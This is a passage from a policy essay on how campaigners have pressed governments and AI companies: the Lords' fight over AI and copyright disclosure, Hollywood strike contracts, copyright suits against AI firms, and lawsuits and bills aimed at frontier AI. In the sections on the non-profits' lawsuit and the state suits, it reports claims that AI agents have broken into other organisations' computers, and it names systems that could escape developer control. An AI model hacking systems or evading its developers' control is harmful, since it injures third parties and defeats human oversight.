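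Finding a named decision-maker is easier. PauseAI has had some success with a specific complaint to a specific person. In August 2025 it published a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and 63 British politicians signed it. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the company could have had other reasons. The tactic also took few resources, and the 63 politicians' names probably influenced the company more than another few hundred marchers would have.

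AI safety campaigners could ask ministers to consult on a frontier AI bill, which would create a deadline. This is a modest request, and creative campaigners have shown how to use a consultation. But AI companies would respond too, and a consultation can postpone a decision. In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

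PauseAI's new supporters already have a smaller opportunity. On 18 November a Commons committee published a list of gaps in British law, which has no mandatory incident reporting, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop dangerous systems, among other gaps (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027. Until then, supporters could write to their MPs about proposals that ministers are expected to answer.

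## How the House of Lords forced the government to report

Ministers answer select committees by convention, but in June 2025 the House of Lords secured a legal duty on them to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026. Peers won it by holding up the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which did not cover copyright when the government introduced it.

The bill covered open banking and similar schemes, digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, new offences for sexual deepfakes, and the preservation of dead children's online data for coroners. Baroness Kidron saw that a bill about data could also deal with the data used to train AI. She is a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party, and she declared interests as chair of the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, and as an adviser to an AI ethics institute at Oxford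 (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). While Labour was in opposition, she had tried to amend an earlier bill in the same way. Maggie Jones, who later resisted her as a minister, said in January 2024 that she hoped the earlier bill would bring "long-overdue copyright protection". Kidron reminded her of this in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), which republishes Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

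### Why peers can delay but rarely prevail

The government has a large majority in the Commons but none in the Lords, so it loses in the Lords when enough other peers vote against it. MPs can then reverse the defeat. Both Houses must agree on the text before a bill can become law, so a disputed bill goes back and forth between them in a stage called ping-pong.

The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let MPs pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year, and peers, who are unelected, normally give way long before that. But the Acts cover only bills that start in the Commons. The data bill had started in the Lords, so peers had the legal power to block it altogether. They held back because of the convention that the elected House has the last word, and because they knew ministers could reintroduce the bill in the Commons.

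Procedure also limited what Kidron could ask for. A bill falls if peers insist on an amendment that MPs have rejected and MPs insist on rejecting it without offering an alternative, which Parliament calls double insistence. To keep arguing without that risk, peers have to send MPs a different amendment each time. MPs can also reject an amendment that would cost public money by invoking "financial privilege", their control over taxation and spending, without giving any other reason. Kidron therefore had to keep rewriting her demand, and she had a strong motive to make it cheaper.

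### How the demand shrank

The Lords figures in the table come from the official lists in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The last Commons figure is a count of individual MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), which may differ slightly from the official total. The other Commons figures come from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and the same site's pages on later votes.

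| Amendment | What it would have required | Lords | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First package | British copyright law for every model marketed in Britain, disclosure work by work, and a regulator able to fine | 145–126 for, 28 January | Government removed it |
| 49B | Disclosure regulations, in draft within 12 months of the bill becoming law | 272–125 for, 12 May | 297–168 against, 14 May |
| 49D | Disclosure regulations, in draft within six months of the government's own report | 289–118 for, 19 May | 195–124 against, 22 May |
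| 49F | A statement to MPs and a draft bill on disclosure, within three months of the report | 242–116 for, 2 June | 317–185 against, 3 June |
| 49F again | The same | 221–116 for, 4 June | 303–189 against, 10 June |
| 49U | A public statement by developers of the unlicensed works they had used | Withdrawn, 11 June | No vote |

The January package was the most ambitious. Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, told MPs that it would apply British copyright law to crawlers and general-purpose models "linked to" the UK, wherever developers had trained them. Companies would have had to identify their crawlers and run separate ones for search and for training, so that websites could appear in search results without admitting a crawler that also collected training data. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could have fined companies that broke the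 rules, and copyright owners could also have sued. The vote of 145 to 126 was formally on a supporting amendment, 44A, about how the Commissioner would report on these duties.

The trade association techUK argued against the package with examples of AI that detects cancer and forecasts floods. Kidron replied that nobody needs Dua Lipa's lyrics to cure cancer. She also said firms with licences would find disclosure easy because they already hold the records. That is true of licensed works, but a developer that has collected billions of web pages may not know who owns most of them.

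The government used its Commons majority to remove the package. Kidron's replacement, 49B, left ministers to write the detailed rules but dictated much of what they had to contain. Under the text published by UK Parliament, owners would be able to identify every individual work of theirs that a developer had used, developers would have to name each crawler and the company behind it, and there would be financial penalties. MPs rejected it because it "would involve charges on public funds", and gave no further reason in the formal notice published by UK Parliament.

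In 49D, Kidron dropped the crawler rules and made enforcement optional. She also tied the timetable to the government's own report on AI and copyright, so that ministers could finish it before making any regulations. The Speaker ruled that even this version engaged financial privilege, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The vote against it looks closer than the others because fewer MPs took part. Beyond the Vote counted 319, shortly before a recess, compared with 502 on 3 June (Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025)).

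The third version, 49F, would have placed duties on a minister and none on AI companies. The minister would have had to give MPs an estimate of how much infringement was taking place and what it cost, and publish a draft bill for committees in both Houses to examine. Because a draft bill is not law, Kidron could ask for more in it, and UK Parliament's text shows that she put enforcement back and added a duty to name the suppliers of training data. MPs no longer relied on financial privilege, and their formal reason, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), was that the statement was "unnecessary". Because 49F required so little, ministers at least had to argue about its substance.

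### Who supplied the votes

Kidron's majority depended heavily on the Conservatives. Only 22 of them voted with her in January, but 156 did on 12 May, and without them she would have lost by 116 to 125. Their numbers then fell to 123, 95 and 83, as their leaders in the Lords grew uneasy about repeated rounds. The Liberal Democrats were steadier, giving her 53 to 60 votes each time. No more than 18 Labour peers rebelled in any vote, with the peak on 19 May (UK Parliament), but the government never got more than 126 votes, so many of its own side must have stayed away.

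Labour MPs were unhappy too, but it did not show in the voting. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher who watched the Commons debate of 22 May from the gallery, counted 13 interventions on the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. He said all 13 expressed concern, and nine came from Labour backbenchers. On 10 June, 300 Labour MPs voted for the government, none voted against and 101 were absent, according to TheyWorkForYou. Some of the absentees may have abstained in protest, but others will have been ill, travelling or busy.

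Kidron's opponents therefore only had to keep Labour MPs from rebelling, which was easy because the amendments came from outside Labour and each vote was on a government bill. Sympathetic speeches by backbenchers are a poor guide to how they will vote.

### The case against legislating piecemeal

Ministers argued that they could not decide what the law should be before analysing 11,500 consultation replies. They also said that disclosure was only one part of the problem. Chris Bryant, the minister who handled the bill in the Commons, asked what use transparency would be if a company refused to comply and nobody could enforce it. Jones told peers that previous governments had rushed laws through, found them inadequate and had to start again. She added that a draft bill could delay reform, because 49F would not take effect until after the government's report.

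This argument has considerable merit. A disclosure rule would serve a different purpose depending on which copyright option Parliament chooses. If Parliament requires developers to get licences, copyright owners want to know about past copying so that they can sue or bargain. If it creates an exception with an opt-out, they mainly need to know whether developers respected their opt-outs. A rule written before that choice might serve neither purpose well. Enforcement also needs a regulator with staff and money, and the elected House is the proper place to decide on those.

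But Kidron had answered part of the argument by waiting for the government's report. On 11 June a peer asked why ministers would not at least take a power they could choose to use later. Jones replied that their existing powers were enough (Westminster Brief). If so, ministers could act without new legislation once the analysis was done, but in August 2026 they were still only considering a statutory disclosure duty. Lord Freyberg, an artist, also made the reasonable point that some companies would obey a disclosure rule even if enforcement were weak.

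The government itself had also prejudged the matter by naming a preferred option when it opened the consultation. Kyle told MPs he regretted this, but peers were bound to be sceptical when he then asked them to keep an open mind.

Several peers suspected the government had another motive, a promise to the United States, whose vice-president had warned foreign governments in February 2025 against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Jones said there were no side deals in the trade agreement, and the debates produced no evidence of any. The government could still have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington without having signed anything.

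### Peers' fear of losing the bill

On 4 June Jones told peers that the bill's collapse would mean losing the help for bereaved parents, the deepfake offences, the smart data schemes, and changes that the government said would save the NHS 140,000 hours of staff time a year. The threat was effective partly because Kidron had earlier campaigned successfully for the measures on children's data and would have lost them.

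Kidron called the threat misleading. She said that if the Lords insisted on 49F, MPs could accept it, offer a substitute or let the bill fall, so only the Commons could end the bill. Lord Russell cited figures from the House's library to show that long disputes were normal. Since 1997, 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through at least three rounds of ping-pong, and two had gone through five.

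She also promised, before the vote, to accept whatever the Commons did next. This reassured peers who wanted to protest without endangering the bill, but it also meant ministers knew they could safely reject 49F again. She won by 105 votes, so she may have conceded more than she needed to, though many of her 221 supporters might not have voted without the promise.

Some of Kidron's allies would no longer vote with her. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had voted for 49D, said he would support the government this time. In the debate, republished by Westminster Brief, he said that the bill was "perilously close" to being lost, that it was time to listen to MPs, and that ministers had made a modest move, though they had handled the issue "appallingly". Lord Brennan of Canton, a former Labour MP, had voted with Kidron three times in May and June. He agreed with her arguments but could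 not vote to insist on an amendment that MPs had clearly rejected, and UK Parliament's official voting list shows him on neither side.

MPs rejected 49F again on 10 June, but they avoided double insistence by sending back the government's own amendments as a substitute. The next day Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher who had voted with Kidron every time, proposed 49U. It would have made AI companies publicly name any copyright works they had used without a licence. Copyright owners would have enforced it through the courts, at no cost to the government. The design was clever because a company could keep its training data private by licensing it.

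Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote, saying he did not want to put torn Labour peers through another one. Kidron was keeping her promise not to press the matter, and the Conservative leadership had said it opposed protracted disputes with the Commons. By then the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on ping-pong. The bill became law on 19 June, according to its page on the UK Parliament website.

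### What the deadline was worth

Ministers had made their main concession before ping-pong began. On 7 May, while the bill was still in the Commons, they proposed a legal duty to publish an economic assessment of each of the four copyright options within 12 months, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). A companion clause required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Ministers were then asking MPs to pass the bill without Kidron's January package, so their defeat in January probably prompted the offer. They may also have wanted something to show the newspapers and musicians who were attacking them.

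The government strengthened its commitment to report during a month of ping-pong, in which the bill passed back and forth between the Commons and the Lords. Ministers cut the deadline for the report from 12 months to nine, promised a progress statement after six, and agreed that the report would cover models trained overseas and how to enforce any rules. They first gave these assurances in the Lords on 2 June, then wrote them into the amendments that both Houses accepted. Vaz (2025), a Labour MP, summarised the outcome for constituents as a new requirement for progress statements.

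The Lords gained little from defeating the government five times. The settlement did not require ministers to legislate, prefer any option or make any company disclose anything. If ministers had accepted 49F, they would have had to publish a draft disclosure bill by June 2026, though a Commons majority could still have shelved it.

The deadline was still useful. The consultation had closed with no timetable for a decision, and ministers who are losing an argument can often wait until the public loses interest. The new law prevented that. It also made officials assess all four options on the same basis, including the two that kept or strengthened copyright. Until then, the government had put its effort into defending the opt-out. Campaigners could plan for the date when ministers had to report, and a Lords committee published its own recommendations before then.

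Ministers published the progress statement in December 2025 and the two main documents on 18 March 2026, the last day the law allowed, which suggests they would have taken longer if they could. They used the reporting duty to announce that they no longer had a preferred option, which the statute did not require. Lord Liddle, the one Labour backbencher who spoke for the government on 2 June, had predicted something like this. He thought Kidron had already "won that battle", because no government could now ignore her concerns, and that she should stop. He was right about the opt-out, but the disclosure duty she was asking for still does not exist.

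### ControlAI's hundred supporters

AI safety advocates have also put considerable effort into lobbying Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has collected the most supporters. Its staff wrote to MPs and peers they did not know, offered each a briefing on extinction risk, and asked those who were persuaded to sign a short public statement. Many had never received such a briefing. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

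The statement cited the experts' warning about extinction and praised the benefits of specialised AI for science and medicine. It said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. It was easy for Labour members to sign because it endorsed their own party's policy. The praise for specialised AI also reassured anyone who feared looking hostile to technology, as the creative campaigns' disclaimers did.

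One-to-one briefings cost little and need no mass membership, and ControlAI's reached politicians whom marches and front pages had not persuaded. But signing does not commit a politician to vote a particular way. Two of the best-known signatories, the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton and the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, split over Kidron's 49B, with Browne voting with the Labour government and Camrose with the Conservative opposition. Both wanted binding rules on powerful AI, but party loyalty would probably put them on opposite sides again if the Lords voted on a frontier AI amendment.

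Members of the devolved legislatures cannot vote at Westminster. Even 100 peers could not have beaten the government in any of Kidron's five divisions, where it got between 116 and 126 votes. A frontier-risk amendment would need the support of one of the larger parties, or of most of the crossbenchers who voted with Kidron.

Kidron's votes put pressure on ministers because the government needed the Lords' agreement to pass a bill it wanted. ControlAI's supporters asked for a bill that did not exist, so they had nothing to delay.

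### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation. On 11 June 2025, in the debate that ended the dispute over the data bill, a Conservative spokesman regretted reports that the AI bill would be at least a year late.

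Jones said in the same debate that the government was considering "more comprehensive" AI legislation, and that she expected it to deal with the creative industries too. The creative campaign may have unintentionally hurt safety advocates by widening the bill. The original promise was a narrow bill about a handful of companies, but a broader one had to wait until ministers settled the copyright dispute, which they had just spent months failing to do.

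In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that the government preferred to regulate mostly through existing regulators. He said it was also looking at a bill that would "go across" them, and he mentioned a consultation (Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). By late 2026 the bill had not appeared, and ministers were struggling to agree on which risks the rules should cover.

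The same government made two promises about AI, and kept to the timetable for the one that had a date in law. The date was not the only difference, since a report is much easier to write than a law that AI companies would fight. That is a reason for safety advocates to ask for a report first. A sympathetic peer could propose that ministers publish, within nine months, an assessment of mandatory testing, incident reporting and the power to halt a system, with a preferred option for each. Ministers could hardly say that this prejudged the outcome, because they wrote a similar duty themselves in 2025.

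Kidron had also asked for a requirement to publish draft legislation after the report, but ministers removed it. Safety advocates would need to keep such a requirement, because without it ministers could again meet the deadline by saying that they had not decided.

The amendment would need a bill on a related subject, because peers cannot attach clauses to unrelated bills. Kidron was able to use a data bill, and a bill on cyber security or online safety might work for frontier AI. In 2025 the government was legislating to remove the remaining hereditary peers, most of whom did not sit with Labour. They supplied 19 of Kidron's 221 votes on 4 June, so she would have won comfortably without them.

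## Strikes, contracts and lawsuits

Ministers can outvote campaigners or keep them waiting, as they did with Kidron. Workers and copyright owners can also put pressure on a company by striking or suing. In the United States, strikes and lawsuits have produced the creative side's most concrete gains, including contracts that restrict how film studios use AI and a payment of $1.5 billion.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

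On 2 May 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike against the studios and streaming companies, which bargain through one alliance. The writers' main grievances were streaming pay and shrinking teams, but they also wanted a rule that nobody could use AI to write or rewrite their material. The studios rejected that and offered annual meetings about new technology, according to Vice. The strike lasted 148 days. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was on strike from 14 July to 9 November, and the two strikes overlapped for nearly eleven weeks.

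The writers returned with four provisions on AI, which the WGA summarised for its members:

- **Credit and pay.** AI output does not count as literary or source material. A studio therefore cannot generate a rough draft, hire a writer to fix it and use the draft to reduce the writer's credit.
- **Choice of tools.** Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot make them use it.
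- **Disclosure.** The company must tell writers if any material it gives them contains AI output.
- **Training.** The Guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids training AI on writers' scripts.

The provision on training left the dispute unresolved and only preserved the Guild's right to raise it later. The writers also didn't get the ban they had first proposed. Studios can still generate outlines and drafts, but they save less money by doing so. The new minimum staffing rules don't mention AI, but they may protect jobs just as well. For example, a series with 13 or more episodes now needs at least six writers once the studio has ordered it.

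The actors were more worried about digital replicas. Under their 2023 contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to create and use a replica, and has to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If a replica made during filming performs scenes the actor would otherwise have shot, the studio pays the actor for the days those scenes would have taken. Studios cannot use replicas of extras to reach the minimum number of extras they must hire. The union got much less on synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying a particular person. Studios only have to notify the union and bargain over payment.

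### What the 2026 contracts added

Both unions agreed new contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers kept their 2023 protections and gained a right to written notice when a company licenses their work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers (WGA), but this does not guarantee payment. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios did not want to set any payment for AI licensing in this round. The writers prioritised their health fund and got $280 million in new money for it from the companies.

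The actors' new contract includes a memorandum in which producers say they do not intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless doing so would bring "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. This is weaker than a ban because producers will be the first to judge what adds value. More than 90 per cent of voting members approved the contract, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

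The new contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. Unions normally promise not to strike during a contract, so the writers and actors have given up their strongest tactic until 2030. AI may change a lot in that time, given that ChatGPT was released less than four years before the writers' new contract began.

### Why most workers cannot copy them

Three conditions helped the strikers. Studios could not replace them, because AI in 2023 could not write a usable film script and audiences expected to see particular actors. The studios bargained as a group, so one agreement covered nearly the whole industry. Almost every established writer and actor belonged to a union that could discipline members who worked during a strike.

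Most other workers lack at least one of these advantages. Only about 6 per cent of American private-sector employees belong to a union. A call centre worker's employer may be able to buy software or hire elsewhere. Novelists and illustrators are usually self-employed, so they have no common employer to strike against and may break competition law if they agree on a minimum price.

AI can also weaken a strike directly, because a games company with a digital replica of a performer's voice could keep producing dialogue while the performer is on strike. Video game performers struck for about eleven months from July 2024 and won the right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Members approved the agreement in July 2025, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* sets out its AI terms. Unions in a similar position would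 be wise to seek such a clause while companies still need their members.

### How a lawsuit over a $20 book became worth billions

Claimants in court normally have to prove how much they lost. An author whose book somebody downloaded from a pirate site has lost perhaps the price of a copy, which would not pay a lawyer for an hour. Under American copyright law, an owner who registered the work in time can instead claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

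The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that the "central library" of more than 7 million pirated books was not. He then let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Authors Alliance (2025), an American group that favours wide access to authors' work, pointed out that $150,000 for each of 7 million books, or just over $1 trillion, would be a "business-ending liability", in the words of the law professor Ed Lee. That total was never likely, because many of the books were duplicates or lacked a valid registration, but nearly all the scenarios in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, came to $1 billion or more.

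The settlement eventually covered more than 482,000 books. The table shows what the total for those books would have been at different awards. The $20 price per copy is hypothetical.

| Award per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $20, the price of a copy | $9.6 million |
| $750, the ordinary legal minimum | $362 million |
| A little over $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful copying | $14.5 billion |
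| $150,000, the maximum for wilful copying | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic could have gone to trial in December 2025 and might have paid less. But if its lawyers thought the chance of an award of $30,000 a book was more than about one in ten, settling for $1.5 billion cost less than the expected award at trial. As a growing company that needed investors, Anthropic also had reason to avoid even a small chance of ruin.

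Combining the claims mattered as much as the size of the awards. Hardly any author would spend years suing for $3,000, but a law firm will sue over 482,000 books for a share of the settlement. The judge awarded the lawyers more than $101 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). This solves Olson's free-rider problem, since authors only had to file a claim. Authors or publishers claimed about 91 per cent of the books (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)), and they will often split the payment.

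Anthropic told an appeals court that the group claim put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025)). Anthropic had a point, and Authors Alliance also opposed the group claim, partly because it doubted that the process was fair to authors who weren't taking part in the case. A settlement reached under that much pressure is poor evidence of who would have won in court.

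The settlement also did not establish that AI companies must pay to train. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could buy a copy of all 482,000 books at $20 each, for under $10 million in total, and train on them without owing licence fees. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said the fair use ruling "remains the law today". That overstates its reach, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

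### Getty's weaker hand in London

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train its Stable Diffusion model. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected that claim, and Getty won only narrow points about trade marks, because some of the model's early images had reproduced its watermark.

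Getty would have had less bargaining power than Bartz even if Stability had trained the model in London. English courts usually base damages on the owner's loss or a reasonable licence fee, and do not award fixed sums per work. In January 2025 the court also refused to let one claimant sue on behalf of about 50,000 photographers and other contributors. British creators therefore had good reason to put more effort into lobbying Parliament than into lawsuits.

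### The American cases in late 2026

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August. The table's entries for Meta and Thomson Reuters are based on a summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), and its entry for the record labels is based on the August map.

| Case | What the dispute is about | Position |
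|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Pirated books | Judge approved the settlement in July 2026; some owners who left it are suing separately |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training on books | Meta won on fair use because the authors argued their case poorly; a trial is due on other issues |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Training a legal research tool | Judge ruled that it was not fair use; appeal court heard arguments in June 2026 |
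| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Training on news articles | Judge is considering whether to rule without a trial |
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | Removing copyright details from articles | Appeal court revived the case on 4 December 2026 |
| Record labels v. Suno and Udio | Training on recordings | One of three labels has settled with Suno, and two of three with Udio |

The New York Times case could matter most. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the newspaper and the other publishers suing with it say OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works. At $750 each in statutory damages, that would be $8.1 billion, although some works may not qualify. If the judge finds that the training was fair use, the publishers get nothing for it. In October OpenAI published extracts from 20 submissions supporting its position, including one from the US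 government. It chose the extracts itself and left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks the training was probably fair use but reproducing web pages in a chatbot's answers probably is not.

### Whether copyright or labour rights help artists more

Some people who want artists to earn more think these lawsuits are the wrong method. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argues that a new right is worth little to artists who have to sell through a handful of powerful companies, because the companies will make them sign it over in their contracts. He would rather give creative workers the right to bargain together across a whole industry, as the screenwriters do.

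Screenwriters illustrate the problem, because the studio usually owns the copyright in a script it has commissioned. If courts ruled that AI companies must pay to train on scripts, the studio would sell the licence, and the writers would have only their right to be notified and to discuss it. A licensed model can also replace a writer as easily as an unlicensed one. Matthew Sag, a law professor, made a related point in support of OpenAI in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). Some claimants say that AI output will flood the market and reduce the value of all human work. Sag argued that copyright is poorly suited to dealing with this alleged harm, because the harm is collective and copyright belongs to individual owners of individual works.

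The critics are right about employees, but their argument is weaker for the self-employed. A novelist or photographer usually owns the copyright and has no employer to bargain with. Copyright is their only leverage now, and the *Bartz* settlement will pay many writers more than some of their books have earned in years. Giving the self-employed bargaining rights would require a change in the law, so they would again have to persuade legislators.

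### The letter from AI company staff

The nearest thing AI safety advocates have to a union campaign is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

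The writers directed their demands at the studios, which could grant them, while the AI staff directed theirs at the government. Some company leaders signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that no company can slow down alone without falling behind, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported as the industry's view. If that is right, a strike at one company would mostly help its rivals.

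AI staff have used their labour as leverage in other disputes. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. OpenAI's staff also had a financial reason to want him back, because they owned shares in a company that might otherwise have collapsed. Those shares would give them a reason not to strike over safety.

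Lab staff meet some of the conditions that helped the writers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and only a handful of companies employ them. But hardly any of these workers belong to a union, and the companies do not bargain together. American law protects employees who strike over pay and working conditions, but a company could argue that which models it trains is a business decision, and might be able to dismiss people who struck over it. The law does not protect managers who strike, which would exclude many of the best-known signatories.

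Staff might face less legal risk than companies when they coordinate. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a CBS News report of a lawsuit accusing several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. Unions that act in their members' own interest are largely exempt from the competition laws behind such claims, though nobody has tested whether the exemption would cover a strike to slow AI.

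Staff could also make conditional pledges, like the conditional pause that marchers in San Francisco demanded from chief executives. Each researcher would promise to stop work on automating AI research once, say, half of their counterparts at every leading company had promised the same. Signing would carry little risk until enough people had joined, but Chinese companies would be an obvious gap. Staff would also have to act early, because they lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs, which many of them want to slow.

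### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own executives and attacks by AI agents on other organisations' computers. Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, has also worked for the creative industries. In June his firm sued OpenAI and Microsoft on behalf of nearly 400 local newspapers (Copyhype (2026)).

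The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that they object to:

- AI systems that improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

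They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a wrong that harms the public in general.

The complaint about hacking looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and AI agents have done it. No law expressly forbids a company from building superintelligence, so the non-profits would have to persuade the judge that building it is unfair or a nuisance. A judge could accept the hacking complaint and order better safeguards without halting any research.

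The non-profits must first show that they are entitled to sue, which lawyers call standing. Copyright owners have it almost automatically in infringement cases, because the law names them as the people who may sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission, so Public Citizen may qualify. Standing is harder to show for public nuisance, because a private claimant normally has to suffer a harm different from everybody else's, and extinction would harm everyone in the same way.

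Even copyright claimants can have trouble establishing standing when they sue over something other than plain infringement. Raw Story, an American news site, and another publisher accused OpenAI of stripping copyright details from their articles. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the publishers had not shown a real injury. McDermott (2026), in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, reports that an appeals court overturned the dismissal this December, reviving the case after two years.

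A bigger difference is that private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can win court orders and recover money that a company took from them, but they cannot win damages. Anthropic settled with authors because it faced a possible bill in the billions. The five AI companies face an order that most judges would hesitate to issue, so they have little reason to offer anything while the case goes on. The non-profits may still get internal documents if the case lasts long enough, since American courts make each side hand over relevant evidence. In *Bartz*, the lawyers questioned dozens of witnesses under oath before the settlement (*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*).

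State governments are better placed to sue, because an attorney general can enforce consumer law and seek penalties without having suffered a loss. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Given the timing, the request may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was under pressure from many directions that month. In October eight more states sued, asking for penalties and for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values.

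Safety advocates could try to give private claimants the same kind of leverage by asking for statutory damages in a frontier AI law. If a company owed $1,000 to every person whose data an escaped agent accessed, whether or not the person could prove a loss, an incident affecting 2 million people would cost it $2 billion. Law firms would then have a reason to look for such incidents. Statutory damages would not help with extinction, since nobody could sue afterward, but they would make companies pay for smaller failures that might come first.

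## When artists and AI safety groups campaigned together in the US

American artists and AI safety advocates had been backing some of the same causes for two years by the time Matthew Platkin was suing AI companies on behalf of both newspapers and non-profits. They failed to get a safety bill past California's governor in 2024, helped stop a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and signed a joint declaration in 2026.

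### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train, a size that probably no released model had reached. In its final form, the developer of such a model would have had to:

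- write a safety plan before training, publish a version of it, and be able to shut the model down
- test before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a weapon or cyberattack
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

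The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused harm, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that meant up to $10 million, then up to $30 million.

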